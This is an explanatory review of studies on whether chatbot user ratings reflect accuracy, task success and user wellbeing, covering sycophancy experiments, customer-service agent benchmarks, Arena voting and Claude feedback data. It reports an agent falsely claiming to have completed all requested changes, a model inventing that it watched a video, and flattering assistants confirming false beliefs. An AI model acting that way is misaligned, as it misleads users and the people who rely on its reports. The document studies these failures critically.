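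The two sets of ratings are compatible if approval rises as a model becomes more agreeable, up to about the level of current models, and then levels off or falls slightly. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest something similar, and when they sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, they found no trend towards greater sycophancy since 2024. If so, a developer who follows ratings has no reason to make a model more sycophantic than it is now, or to remove its existing sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, but Naveed and Fain did, and satisfaction fell.

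### Approval over three weeks

People might enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this over three weeks by randomly assigning 1,364 people to an agreeable AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with an AI had twelve conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

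Throughout the three weeks, people with the agreeable AI rated their conversations as more helpful than people with the other two AIs did, and felt better afterwards. They also felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral AI. They were more inclined to act on the advice they received.

The bonus for completing every conversation may have hidden some boredom, since people outside the study can stop using a flattering chatbot when they tire of it. About 84% of participants with an AI completed every conversation, and dropout rates were similar across the three versions. Three weeks is also short compared with how long people may use a chatbot.

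People who used the agreeable AI became less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent about as much time with other people as expected, so the change seems to have been in how they felt about that time. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the AI making participants feel almost as understood as the people around them did. The difference is small and the measure was exploratory, so the result needs repeating. If the result holds, the agreeable AI had a later effect on users that their ratings of each conversation didn't reveal, because those ratings stayed high throughout.

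In a separate study by the same team, 500 participants had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without labels and in random order, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. They picked the agreeable version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. This resembles a preference vote, although participants were judging whole conversations rather than single responses.

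People who picked the agreeable version were more likely to say that it had understood them best, while people who picked the challenging version were more likely to say that it had given the most objective advice. The share who said that their choice had given the most useful advice didn't differ significantly between the groups. The 54.6% vote is therefore probably an accurate measure of which AI made people feel understood, but it isn't a measure of which gave better advice. Nearly half of the participants chose one of the less agreeable versions, so a preference for agreement is common but far from universal.

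### Labels and expectations

If expectancy disconfirmation is right, people should be less satisfied with the same answer when they expected more from it. Most of the relevant experiments keep the text the same and vary whether people think a person or an AI wrote it.

In their third experiment, which used the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied who participants thought had written the answers. All 801 participants read AI-written answers, but those who believed a person had written them rated them an estimated 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale and trusted them more. The authorship label acted as a confounder, because the text was the same and the label had no significant effect on how far the advice changed participants' views of the dispute.

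The content of a text can still affect ratings more than its label does. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice written by either a person or a language model, under labels that might be false. They rated advice higher on average when it was labelled as human (3.91) than when it was labelled as AI (3.60). Regardless of the label, they also rated the AI's advice higher than the human advice (4.05 against 3.46). In standard deviations, the true source made about twice as much difference as the label (0.53 against 0.26).

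Other results suggest that a human label raises ratings more reliably than an AI label lowers them. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge flawed arguments, average evaluations were 3.90 with a human label, 3.14 with an AI label and 3.02 with no label. The difference between the AI label and no label was not significant. This analysis included only participants who correctly remembered the label, and they may have been paying more attention. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) lists earlier experiments on online articles in which an AI label lowered people's ratings of accuracy or quality, and others in which it had no significant effect.

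Disconfirmation predicts that people will rate the same text lower when they expect more from its source. If people expect better advice from a person than from an AI, these ratings moved in the opposite direction, since the text got higher ratings when it was attributed to a person. One explanation is that a label changes what readers perceive. Someone who believes that a friend wrote a sympathetic sentence may find more sympathy in it, and this could outweigh any rise in their standards. A label can more easily change how people perceive sympathy or literary style than how they perceive a program that crashes. It may also change what people value, since concern from a person can mean more than the same words from a machine, so changing the label doesn't test the effect of expectations alone.

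Ratings also moved towards expectations in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), where researchers told some people that an AI was adapting a task to their physiological signals, although it wasn't. The description raised people's expectations, and they rated their performance higher. Lowering expectations may be more difficult. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people performed better and faster with a fake AI system even after researchers told them to expect it to work badly. Anyone who tries to lower expectations by calling a chatbot mediocre should therefore check that users believe it.

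There is little evidence about how expectations of chatbots affect ratings. These experiments compare AI with people, or a supposed AI with no AI, and the placebo studies measured performance rather than satisfaction with an answer. None of them compared thumbs-up clicks with preference votes after users were told that the same answer came from a better or worse model. The experiments give reason to doubt that high expectations always lower ratings, but they can't show whether expectations raise or lower the ratings of a single chatbot answer.

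In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and AI models judged literary passages with true labels, false labels or none, and both favoured passages labelled as human-written. The bias was about as strong when the other label was "written by an award-winning AI". These results support Arena's practice of hiding the models' names until after the vote.

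## Ratings compared with correct answers and completed tasks

One way to test a rating is to check independently whether the conversation achieved its purpose. *GAUGE*, by three researchers at Amazon, did this for 150 customer-service conversations. People's satisfaction with a conversation did not predict whether the AI agent had completed the task.

In each conversation, an AI agent worked for a shop or an airline and another AI model played the customer. A program then compared the company's records with those a correct solution would have left. Three people who didn't know the outcome read and scored every conversation.

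The agent failed in 23 of the 40 conversations that satisfied the panel (57.5%) and in 63 of the other 110 (57.3%). Higher scores went with slightly more failure (a rank correlation of -0.147), but this could be due to chance. With only 40 satisfying conversations, the true failure rate for such conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 71%, so the study could have missed a modest link between satisfaction and failure in either direction.

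In one conversation, a customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to the same colour, size, neckline and fabric. The agent said it had made both changes, and the panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7. But it had got 12 of its 13 actions right and had left one order unchanged. A reader couldn't have known this from the conversation, though a real customer would have found out when the wrong shirt arrived.

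### The panel's instructions and the simulated customers

The instructions may partly explain the result. The researchers asked the panel to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and explained that an agent can feel great to use without solving the problem. Raters following these instructions might ignore a failure they noticed. But the panel also scored how helpful the agent seemed, and 63.3% of the conversations with high helpfulness scores had also failed. The panel's scores for satisfaction, helpfulness, respect, clarity and willingness to return mostly rose and fell together, so the raters had probably formed a single impression of each conversation.

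The simulated customers may also have made the agents' failures harder to notice. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks from an earlier version of the same benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). When an agent made a mistake, people objected, while AI customers tended to adjust without complaining. *GAUGE*'s raters therefore probably read conversations with fewer complaints than real ones contain. In one airline conversation, the simulated customer replied "That's everything I needed" after the agent had made the wrong booking.

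In Zhou and colleagues' study, people played the customer themselves and then rated the agent. Their judgments of quality were still "largely orthogonal" (nearly unrelated) to the automatic result. The finding in *GAUGE* is therefore less likely to come only from using onlookers as raters, although no one in either study needed the task done in real life.

The automatic result is also an imperfect measure of good service. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent passes in the earlier version of the benchmark only if the final database exactly matches a single prescribed state and the agent's messages contain all the information the customer asked for. An agent that gets one of several orders wrong scores zero, the same as an agent that does nothing.

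Sometimes an agent should refuse a customer's request because company policy forbids it. The customer may then dislike an agent that acted correctly. Zhou and colleagues let participants record that a policy had prevented the task, but the automatic check gives a correct refusal the same mark as a completed request, and *GAUGE* doesn't report refusals separately. If many of the successes in *GAUGE* were refusals, satisfaction could be a poor measure of correct service but still a good measure of whether customers got what they wanted.

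### Single conversations and whole agents

The panel's conversations came from twelve versions of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had deliberately made four of the versions worse, for instance by cutting conversations off after six steps. The 57.5% failure rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often a real company fails its satisfied customers.

Three of the four crippled versions received the lowest average scores of all twelve versions (2.69, 2.94 and 3.12). The fourth completed no tasks but averaged 4.64, the second-highest score, because its conversations read well until they stopped. Across the twelve versions, the panel's average score correlates with the success rate at about 0.5. Twelve versions are too few to be confident, but the averages look more informative than the individual scores.

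These two results are consistent if the panel tended to prefer failed conversations to successful ones among the eight working versions. Correct refusals could produce that pattern.

*GAUGE* also tested 25 agents of very different ability in about 3,700 conversations. An AI judge played the part of an ordinary shopper and scored satisfaction from the conversation alone. When two agents' success rates differed by at least ten percentage points, the judge gave the less successful agent the higher average score in about 10% of pairs. Among pairs with closer success rates, this happened in about 30%.

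Although the satisfaction scores came from an AI judge rather than people, they tracked the human panel's scores closely (a correlation of about 0.85). As with hospitals, average ratings over many conversations can identify the better agent even when a single rating reveals almost nothing. *GAUGE* concludes that satisfaction carries "essentially no information about task success". That fairly describes the panel's individual ratings but is too broad for comparisons between good and bad agents.

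### A judge that knows the task

Another AI judge in *GAUGE* knew what the customer wanted and saw a log of everything the agent had looked up or changed. It did better than the human panel and better than the AI judge that saw only the conversation:

| Judge | Conversations | Failures among those judged satisfactory | Failures among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | The panel's 150 | 57.5% | 57.3% |
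| AI judge that saw only the conversation | The panel's 150 | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| AI judge that knew the task and saw the actions | The panel's 150 | 47.6% | 57.3% |
| AI judge that saw only the conversation | About 3,700, with 25 agents | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| AI judge that knew the task and saw the actions | About 3,700, with 25 agents | 20.0% | 40.2% |

In the airline conversation, the customer had asked for the cheapest business-class round trip on the same dates, and the agent booked something else. The judge that saw only the conversation gave it 7 out of 7, while a judge that could compare the request with the booking gave it 1. The extra information didn't always help, since the second judge also gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7.

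The better-informed judge halved the failure rate in the large set but reduced it by only about ten points in the panel's sample. The large set includes weak models, whose failures were probably easier to spot. The judge's 20.0% and the panel's 57.5% come from different conversations, so comparing them exaggerates the judge's advantage.

*GAUGE* attributes the improvement to better evidence, but the judges' instructions also differed. The researchers told the better-informed judge to consider first whether the agent had followed policy and solved the problem, but told the human panel to rate how the service felt. To find out which difference mattered, they needed to show people the task and the log and ask whether the agent had succeeded. The table can't show that AI judges are better than people who have the same evidence.

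### Ratings from people using a maths tutor

In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), online workers chose a challenging maths problem, discussed it with one of nine AI models acting as a tutor, rated the interaction from 1 to 10 and submitted an answer. *GAUGE* used 50 of these conversations. Users had rated 31 of them 8 or higher, and 12 of those 31 (38.7%) ended in a wrong answer.

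*GAUGE* compares this 38.7% failure rate with a limit of 20%, the highest rate its researchers would accept from a release test. The figure shows that satisfied users often had wrong answers, but telling whether the ratings were informative also requires the failure rate for all 50 conversations, which the paper doesn't give. That rate could be anywhere from 24%, if the other 19 conversations all ended in right answers, to 62%, if they all ended in wrong ones, so highly rated conversations may have failed either more or less often than average.

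One problem was to find how many passes eleven players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor worked out that one player makes 30 passes, then confirmed 165 as the total. The correct total is 11 × 30, or 330. The user could have caught the mistake with that one multiplication, but rated the tutor 10 out of 10.

The tutor did not cause every wrong answer. Dou and colleagues found 34 pairs of users who had worked on the same problem with the same model. In 12 of the pairs (35.3%), only one user reached the right answer. A user can reasonably give a tutor a high rating and then make their own mistake. The models date from 2024, and current ones would make far fewer mistakes on such problems.

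A correct final answer is also weak evidence of learning, because the tutor may have supplied it. To find out whether people can judge what an AI tutor has taught them, researchers would need to test them later without its help. People's sense of how much they have learned can be wrong, as it was for the physics students who felt they had learned less from active classes.

### When people choose the correct answer

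Votes between two answers to a maths question are a fairer test of whether people can recognise accurate answers, since voters can compare the two directly. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) searched Arena's voting data and identified 2,773 maths questions with a definite answer. They had two AI models mark both responses to each question and kept the 2,143 on which the models agreed.

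In 23% of these cases, one response was right and the other wrong. Users picked the right one in 74% of those cases. The remaining 26% may include ties as well as votes for the wrong answer, so it could overstate how often people preferred an error. Across the maths questions, correctness and preference had a rank correlation of 0.71. This is strong evidence that votes can contain information about accuracy.

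The result may somewhat overstate voters' accuracy, because the researchers dropped the questions on which the AI markers disagreed. These probably included some of the hardest questions, which users would also have struggled to judge. Jung and colleagues found that the mistaken votes involved complicated formulas or precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

Both responses were correct in 67% of cases, and users still chose a winner in 56% of those. Users therefore cast roughly 800 votes for one correct answer over another, compared with about 365 for a correct answer over a wrong one. Most choices between correct answers must have depended on something other than the final answer, such as the explanation. A developer who counts all the votes together will get a score that reflects accuracy less than the 74% suggests.

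People can also prefer agents that complete more tasks. In *PIPA*, Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) showed 16 graduate-level participants pairs of customer-service conversations and asked which was more satisfactory. For the retail tasks, the researchers chose two agents with the same average score on five measures, including task completion. One agent completed 36% of its tasks and the other 15%, and participants significantly preferred the more successful agent.

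It isn't clear that completion caused the preference. With success rates that low, both agents would fail in about half or more of randomly chosen pairs, so completion could not have decided those choices. The agents also differed in other ways that the equal averages don't show. Kim and colleagues compared preferences with each agent's overall success rate but didn't report whether participants chose the successful conversation within each pair.

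The two agents completed the same share of the airline tasks (26%), so this half of the study couldn't test how completion affects satisfaction. Participants preferred the agent that scored better on the other measures, such as following policy and keeping track of the request. Their satisfaction therefore depended on more than the result, but it was partly a response to the agent's competence rather than its manner.

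### What users' complaints reveal

Users sometimes know about a fault that an AI judge misses. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected written objections from real conversations with chatbots. They asked models to improve each criticised response, once with the user's objection and once without it. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it. A smaller model fixed it in 53% with the objection and 26% without.

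The researchers then had a stronger AI model judge the two revisions. When only the revision that used the objection had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time if the large model had written it and 54% if the smaller model had. Replacing users' opinions with an AI judge's could therefore discard useful information.

These figures depend heavily on an automatic check of whether each revision had dealt with the objection. On real conversations, human reviewers agreed only weakly with that check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). In a separate experiment, the researchers inserted known errors into good responses. The reviewers agreed with the check much better there (0.81), and feedback again helped, raising the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. But an AI model wrote the feedback in that experiment, so the results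 don't measure how often real users are right.

Written complaints also contain much more information than ratings do, because a complaint such as "The date is wrong" identifies what to fix. An AI filter judged only 47.9% of the written complaints to be relevant to everyone who asked the same question. Some of the others reflected one person's needs, as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and only later mentioned that it should be vegan. A developer with only thumbs ratings couldn't separate these complaints from the ones relevant to everyone.

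### Ordinary users compared with experts

Many answers cannot be checked automatically, so researchers compare users' opinions with those of specialists. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) studied advice for people whose partners use phones, shared accounts or trackers to monitor or harass them. Two researchers evaluated 268 answers from four chatbots, using guidance from organisations that support survivors. They judged 86% of them inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect.

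The team then asked 114 survivors how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be. These questions measure approval of the advice, which is close to satisfaction but not quite the same. Most survivors felt at least somewhat confident. They didn't rate the answers that the experts considered perfect significantly higher than the others. But only 22 answers were considered perfect, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

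Survivors were most confident about answers from Aimee, a chatbot designed for people in abusive relationships. Experts rated 74% of its answers unsafe, the highest share of the four chatbots. Survivors were least confident about Ruth, another specialised chatbot, which also had the highest share of inaccurate answers (62%). But survivors may have rated Ruth lower because of the length of its answers, which they often called overwhelming in their comments.

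Survivors did recognise some dangers. They mentioned the risk of provoking the abuser 72 times in their comments, and the experts had recorded the lack of a warning about escalation 80 times. Personal experience probably helped survivors notice that risk. Other omissions would have been harder to notice, and so to mark down, without technical knowledge. For example, restoring a phone's apps from a backup can reinstall spyware, and the experts found 33 answers that failed to explain how to use a backup safely.

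Users and experts agreed somewhat better in a study of health coaching. Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance over Style*, had 31 people discuss a concern such as poor sleep with five versions of an AI coach. Three professional coaches then read the 155 conversations and answered the same questions about them as the users had. Agreement, measured by intraclass correlation (where 1 is perfect), was 0.52 for usability and 0.48 for both goal-setting and the working relationship, but only 0.25 for how well the AI had motivated the user.

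The professionals told the researchers that a good coach explores why a client wants to change. Users were less satisfied, on average, when the AI did this. They may have disliked a question that was useful to them. But the versions that asked most about motives included one that asked too many questions in general, which users reasonably disliked. Srinivas and colleagues didn't check whether anyone slept better afterwards, so we can't tell from the study whether the users or the professionals were the better judges.

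### How fast programmers work and how fast they feel

Programmers can check AI-written code by running it, but they find it harder to judge how much time AI saves. METR (2026), a research institute that evaluates AI models, reports that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers in a trial it ran from February to June 2025. Willison (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, quotes the result that tasks took 19% longer with AI. According to Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, the trial covered 246 real tasks by sixteen developers, who believed AI had made them 20% faster.

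A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers thought AI had cut the time by roughly 20%. They did each task only once, so they couldn't directly compare the times with and without AI. AI may also have made the work less tiring, and people can mistake easier work for faster work. A developer could therefore have good reasons to like the tool and still be wrong about whether it saved time.

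The 19% slowdown is out of date as a measure of AI tools. METR began another experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but judged the results unreliable because more and more developers were declining to take part, not wanting to work without AI. If the people who benefit most stay away, the experiment will underestimate the benefit. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, though METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

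Refusing to work without a tool is a stronger sign of satisfaction than a thumbs-up, because the person refusing gives something up. It still doesn't show whether the tool saves time or makes the work more pleasant.

Clawdbytes' *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Tech Worker Productivity* (2026) summarises a later survey by the same institute. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The researchers had expected such a gap, since people may use AI for tasks that are easy to automate but matter less. Respondents estimated that in March 2025 AI had made their work about 1.3 times as valuable.

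That estimate covers part of the period in which the trial found a slowdown. It doesn't directly contradict the trial, because the respondents were different people and value isn't the same as speed. But the trial gives reason to doubt the exact size of any self-reported gain, including the threefold speedup, even if AI now saves most programmers time.

### When users can see whether an answer was good

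Users' judgments seem most reliable when the answer contains what they need to check it and checking is easy. Arena voters usually chose the correct maths answer, but made mistakes on discounts and taxes that many could have checked with a calculator. The maths student needed only one multiplication to catch the tutor's error. The reliability of users' judgments therefore depends more on whether they check the answer than on whether they are able to.

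Users sometimes can't see the result of a task until after the conversation. The customer with the T-shirts would not have been able to judge the agent well until opening the parcel. A company could learn more about such tasks by asking for the rating after delivery, when a failed order would be obvious. Hospital surveys sometimes benefit from the same delay.

Waiting to ask for a rating doesn't help when users never see the information they need to judge the response. A programmer who finishes a task with AI won't learn how long it would have taken without it, and a survivor may never discover that a response left out a warning. Experiments can compare completion times with and without AI, and experts can check responses for missing warnings.

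None of these studies varied only how easily people could check the answer. The Arena voters compared two responses and could decide what "better" meant, while the panel in *GAUGE* read one conversation at a time and was asked to rate how it felt. Their results may differ as much because of what people were asked to judge as because of the tasks.

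## What large collections of user votes show

Only about 2% of the votes that Arena released in 2025 were on maths questions with a definite answer. Most of the other prompts ask for things like advice, explanations or stories, which nobody can simply mark right or wrong. To learn from the votes on these prompts, researchers have to estimate how much each feature of a response adds to its chance of winning.

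### Accuracy and length in Arena votes

Fradkin and colleagues made such an estimate from 115,396 votes on responses by 105 models. An AI judge scored the factual accuracy of every response from 0 to 10. A score of 10 meant every checkable claim was correct, 6 or 7 allowed for a minor error, and 0 or 1 meant the response was fundamentally wrong or made up. In one response that scored 0, the model wrote that it had watched a YouTube video, and it invented the time when a certain player came up to bat.

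The researchers call each response's score in the Bradley-Terry formula its utility. Inaccuracy lowers the utility, and style features raise or lower it. The researchers estimate the size of each effect from the votes, so they don't have to decide in advance how much accuracy or length matters.

For the average voter, the penalty is 0.29 for a response scored 7 and 1.3 for one scored 3, compared with a perfect score. An extra standard deviation of length adds 0.39. Judging by the spread of lengths in the sample, that means a response roughly three times as long. The last two rows of this table combine the estimates for accuracy and length:

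| Response A | Response B | Utility of A minus utility of B | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 7 | Scored 3 | 1.3 - 0.29 = 1.01 | 73% |
| Scored 10 | Scored 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| One standard deviation longer | Same score, ordinary length | 0.39 | 60% |
| Scored 7, one standard deviation longer | Scored 10, ordinary length | -0.29 + 0.39 = 0.10 | 52% |
| Scored 3, one standard deviation longer | Scored 10, ordinary length | -1.3 + 0.39 = -0.91 | 29% |

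Accuracy affects votes most, but mainly because voters reject badly wrong responses. Extra length can make up for a minor error but not a serious one. This matters for comparisons between good models, because 40% of the responses in the sample already had a perfect score. When both responses are nearly or fully correct, length can easily decide the vote.

The votes can't show whether people overlook small errors or notice them and care more about something else. A preference for length may also be reasonable. The judge had instructions to score only accuracy and ignore helpfulness, so a longer response with the same score may contain more that the user needed. The 0.39 could therefore reflect a preference for useful detail as well as for length itself.

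Arena votes also contain information about models as a whole. Fradkin and colleagues calculated a score for each model from votes alone. A model's results on standard benchmarks, how much text it can take in at once and whether it reasons before answering together explained 58% of the variation in those scores. The link between votes and benchmark results weakened by about half once the researchers accounted for the accuracy and style of the responses. This suggests that stronger models win partly because their answers are more accurate and better formatted.

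### Doubts about the accuracy scores

The conclusion that small errors matter little depends on how well an AI judge recognises small errors. Fradkin and colleagues had a second AI judge rescore a sample of responses, and the two judges placed 81% of them in the same band (low, middle or high). The second judge agreed with 91% of the high scores but only 46% of the middle ones.

Random mistakes by the judge would make accuracy look less important to voters than it is. If some responses scored 7 were actually perfect, voters would have had no reason to prefer a response scored 10 over them. But the judge could also miss the same errors as the voters, which would make voters look better at recognising accuracy than they are. Agreement between two AI judges doesn't rule this out, because both may miss those errors.

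Before any adjustment for style, the response with the higher accuracy score won 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win, and 64% of the time when the two scores fell in different bands. Both figures are below the 74% that Jung and colleagues found for maths questions with one right and one wrong answer. Many of the responses in the larger sample differed by only a point or two, and some had little to check. For purely creative requests, the judge scored consistency and whether the response followed the instructions.

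Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16% of users put no weight on accuracy. This figure depends on their assumption that nobody prefers a less accurate answer. Without that assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers fits the data equally well. A version that divides users into three groups fits better. In that version, 35% of users give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it more than five times the average.

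The researchers analysed each vote separately instead of following people over time, so the 16% may not be a fixed group of careless users. The same person might ignore accuracy when asking for a birthday poem and insist on it when asking about a medicine. The estimates give this some support, since accuracy had less effect on votes for the kinds of prompt where long, heavily formatted answers tended to win.

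### Shared tastes and individual tastes

Most voters like longer responses. Only an estimated 9% prefer shorter ones, so collecting more votes won't remove the advantage of length. Voters are much more divided over emoji, which 46% dislike, and tables. On average, a table slightly raises a response's chance of winning, but 42% of voters would prefer the same response without it.

With accuracy and other features held constant, responses that a classifier labelled assertive did slightly worse than those labelled neither assertive nor tentative, and tentative ones did worse still. In the experiment with hidden instructions, by contrast, assertive texts got higher ratings. The effects in the vote data are tiny (a tentative response would win about 47.5% of the time), and users differed considerably. Ordinary responses may also vary less in assertiveness than responses written to follow instructions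 about tone.

These differences make it harder to name a single best model. In a simulation with ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average utility, but a different model suited 53% of users better. When each simulated user was given the response that best matched their tastes and the prompt, it beat Gemini's response 65% of the time, even though the chosen models had lower benchmark scores on average. No real users voted in this simulation, and it assumes that people's tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next. If that assumption holds, votes contain useful information about which responses suit which users, but a leaderboard loses much of it by averaging everyone's votes.

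### Style control

Arena's users noticed long ago that some models ranked surprisingly high. LMSYS (2024), the research group that created the site, responded with a method called style control, which tries to remove the effect of length and formatting from the scores. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how they added these features to the Bradley-Terry formula. For length alone, it becomes

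P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(sA - sB + g × d)))

where sA and sB are the models' scores, d is the difference in length and g is how much that difference affects the vote. To calculate d, they divide the difference by the combined length:

d = (TA - TB)/(TA + TB)

Here TA and TB are the lengths in tokens, the pieces of words that models process. Responses of 520 and 500 tokens give a d of 0.02, while responses of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. The division is needed because 20 extra tokens are hardly noticeable in a long answer but double the length of a 20-token one.

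The computer estimates the models' scores and g together, which is possible because every model writes some long answers and some short ones. In an invented example, model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.41. If g is 1 and A's answers are usually longer, with a d of 0.3, length accounts for 0.30 of that gap. With answers of equal length, the gap would be 0.11, and A would win only about 53% of the votes.

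In 2024, the correction moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, both small models, below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Length had a far larger effect than the other features that Li and colleagues included, such as headings, bold text and lists.

Style control can remove too much, because a stylistic feature may be correlated with quality. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. Style control would then attribute some of the explanation's effect to length. They noted that their analysis was observational and hoped to run randomised trials, which could vary length while keeping the content the same.

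The correction can also remove too little, because it covers only the features that someone has measured. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji and tone to the calculation. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick then fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. Before any correction, responses with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks the negative responses won probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. In those cases the user requested the tone, so treating it as a confounder would be wrong.

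The 64% doesn't isolate the effect of tone, since cheerful responses may also be longer or better. When Fradkin and colleagues held accuracy, length and other features constant, a positive tone raised a response's chance of winning only from 50% to about 51%. They used different votes and a different classifier, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is a reason not to treat a simple win rate as evidence of what voters want.

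Neither correction accounts for agreement with the user or for errors that voters don't notice. A model that agrees with whatever its users believe would keep any votes it gained that way, unless its flattery also showed up as length, emoji or a cheerful tone.

### How Arena corrects its scores now

Style control seems to have become Arena's standard method for ordinary chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the site made uncorrected scores the default for its new leaderboard of models that search the web, because style had different effects there. That exception implies that corrected scores were already the default elsewhere. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard with a similar method, which controls for length and formatting, and also for loading time so that a model doesn't gain votes simply by answering sooner.

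Arena has since found more confounders. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Users tended to prefer the response on the left. They also tended to prefer models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, perhaps because those responses better fitted its existing style. Arena added both effects to its formula in May 2026, as it had done with length.

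These corrections make the scores fairer but also more dependent on decisions about what counts as quality. Most people would agree that a response shouldn't win because it is on the left, but whether it should win for being longer depends on whether the leaderboard is meant to measure accuracy or what users like. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that the ranking code and some of the votes are public, so outsiders can check how much each decision affects the scores. The same policy lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model privately, which gives them a chance to tune for votes.

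Some of Arena's newer leaderboards rely less on votes. One for AI agents, which carry out longer tasks, launched in June 2026 and uses people's behaviour, such as whether they download the finished file, object or try again. These measures don't require users to stop and give an opinion, but they are also indirect, since a user may download a file before finding the mistake in it.

### Thumbs data from Claude conversations

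Arena voters choose between two responses, usually at the start of a conversation. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can cover long conversations about a user's own life, where a response could do more harm. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used AI models to look for conversations in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs (for example, by confirming that government agencies are persecuting them), replace the user's values (by declaring a partner toxic) or lead the user to act against their own values (by writing a romantic message for them to send word for word).

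Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up in every subject area, so the difference doesn't arise simply because people rate relationship advice more generously than help with code.

In some conversations, users' own messages suggested that they had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs. The share of thumbs-up in these conversations was well below average, and many of the users expressed regret. In a separate sample of Claude conversations, people who had sent messages written by the assistant made comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

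However, the share of thumbs-up was above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. People who believe a conspiracy theory have no reason to mark down an assistant that confirmed it, because they think it told them the truth. This fits the pattern in hospitals and classrooms, where ratings reflected the results people could observe.

The contrast between regret and false belief comes partly from the method. The researchers identified harmful actions largely from expressions of regret, so those conversations were likely to have low ratings. Someone who acted on bad advice and never returned to complain would not have appeared in that group. The low ratings show that users mark down responses when they recognise the harm, but not how often they recognise it.

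The higher ratings for risky conversations could also be partly circular. A conversation is more likely to count as risky when the user keeps asking for instructions and accepts them gratefully, and a grateful user is also more likely to press thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues also point out that users' feedback applied to the whole conversation rather than the risky response, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful response. The data therefore don't show that the risky behaviour caused the higher ratings, only that it wasn't unpleasant enough to lower them.

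Errors by the AI classifier add to the uncertainty. More than 95% of its labels were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. If a person rated a conversation as mildly risky and the classifier rated it as moderate, the two labels would still count as within one level.

Serious cases are too rare to noticeably affect an average rating. In a random sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%, or about one in 2,100. Even if all of those users had pressed thumbs-down, the overall share of thumbs-up would have fallen by less than 0.05 percentage points. Developers who want to find such conversations have to search for them directly.

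### Who votes

Ratings may come from only a small share of users. The voting rate on OpenAIReview's comments, for example, was 2.5%. Sharma and colleagues warn that people who rate Claude conversations differ from Claude users in general, and that problematic conversations may be more common among those rated.

The mix of raters can also change over time. Risky conversations became more common in Claude's thumbs data during 2025, especially from about June. One possible reason is that the models improved. If users rated fewer conversations because of basic failures, personal conversations would make up a larger share of the ratings even if they were no more common than before. The researchers couldn't distinguish this from other explanations, such as new models behaving differently or users becoming more willing to confide in Claude.

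A small group of devoted voters doesn't seem to dominate Arena's results. According to *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published when the site was called LMArena, about 70% of votes are the first in their session. This means an average of 1.4 votes per session, although one person can start many sessions. Arena also removes votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal.

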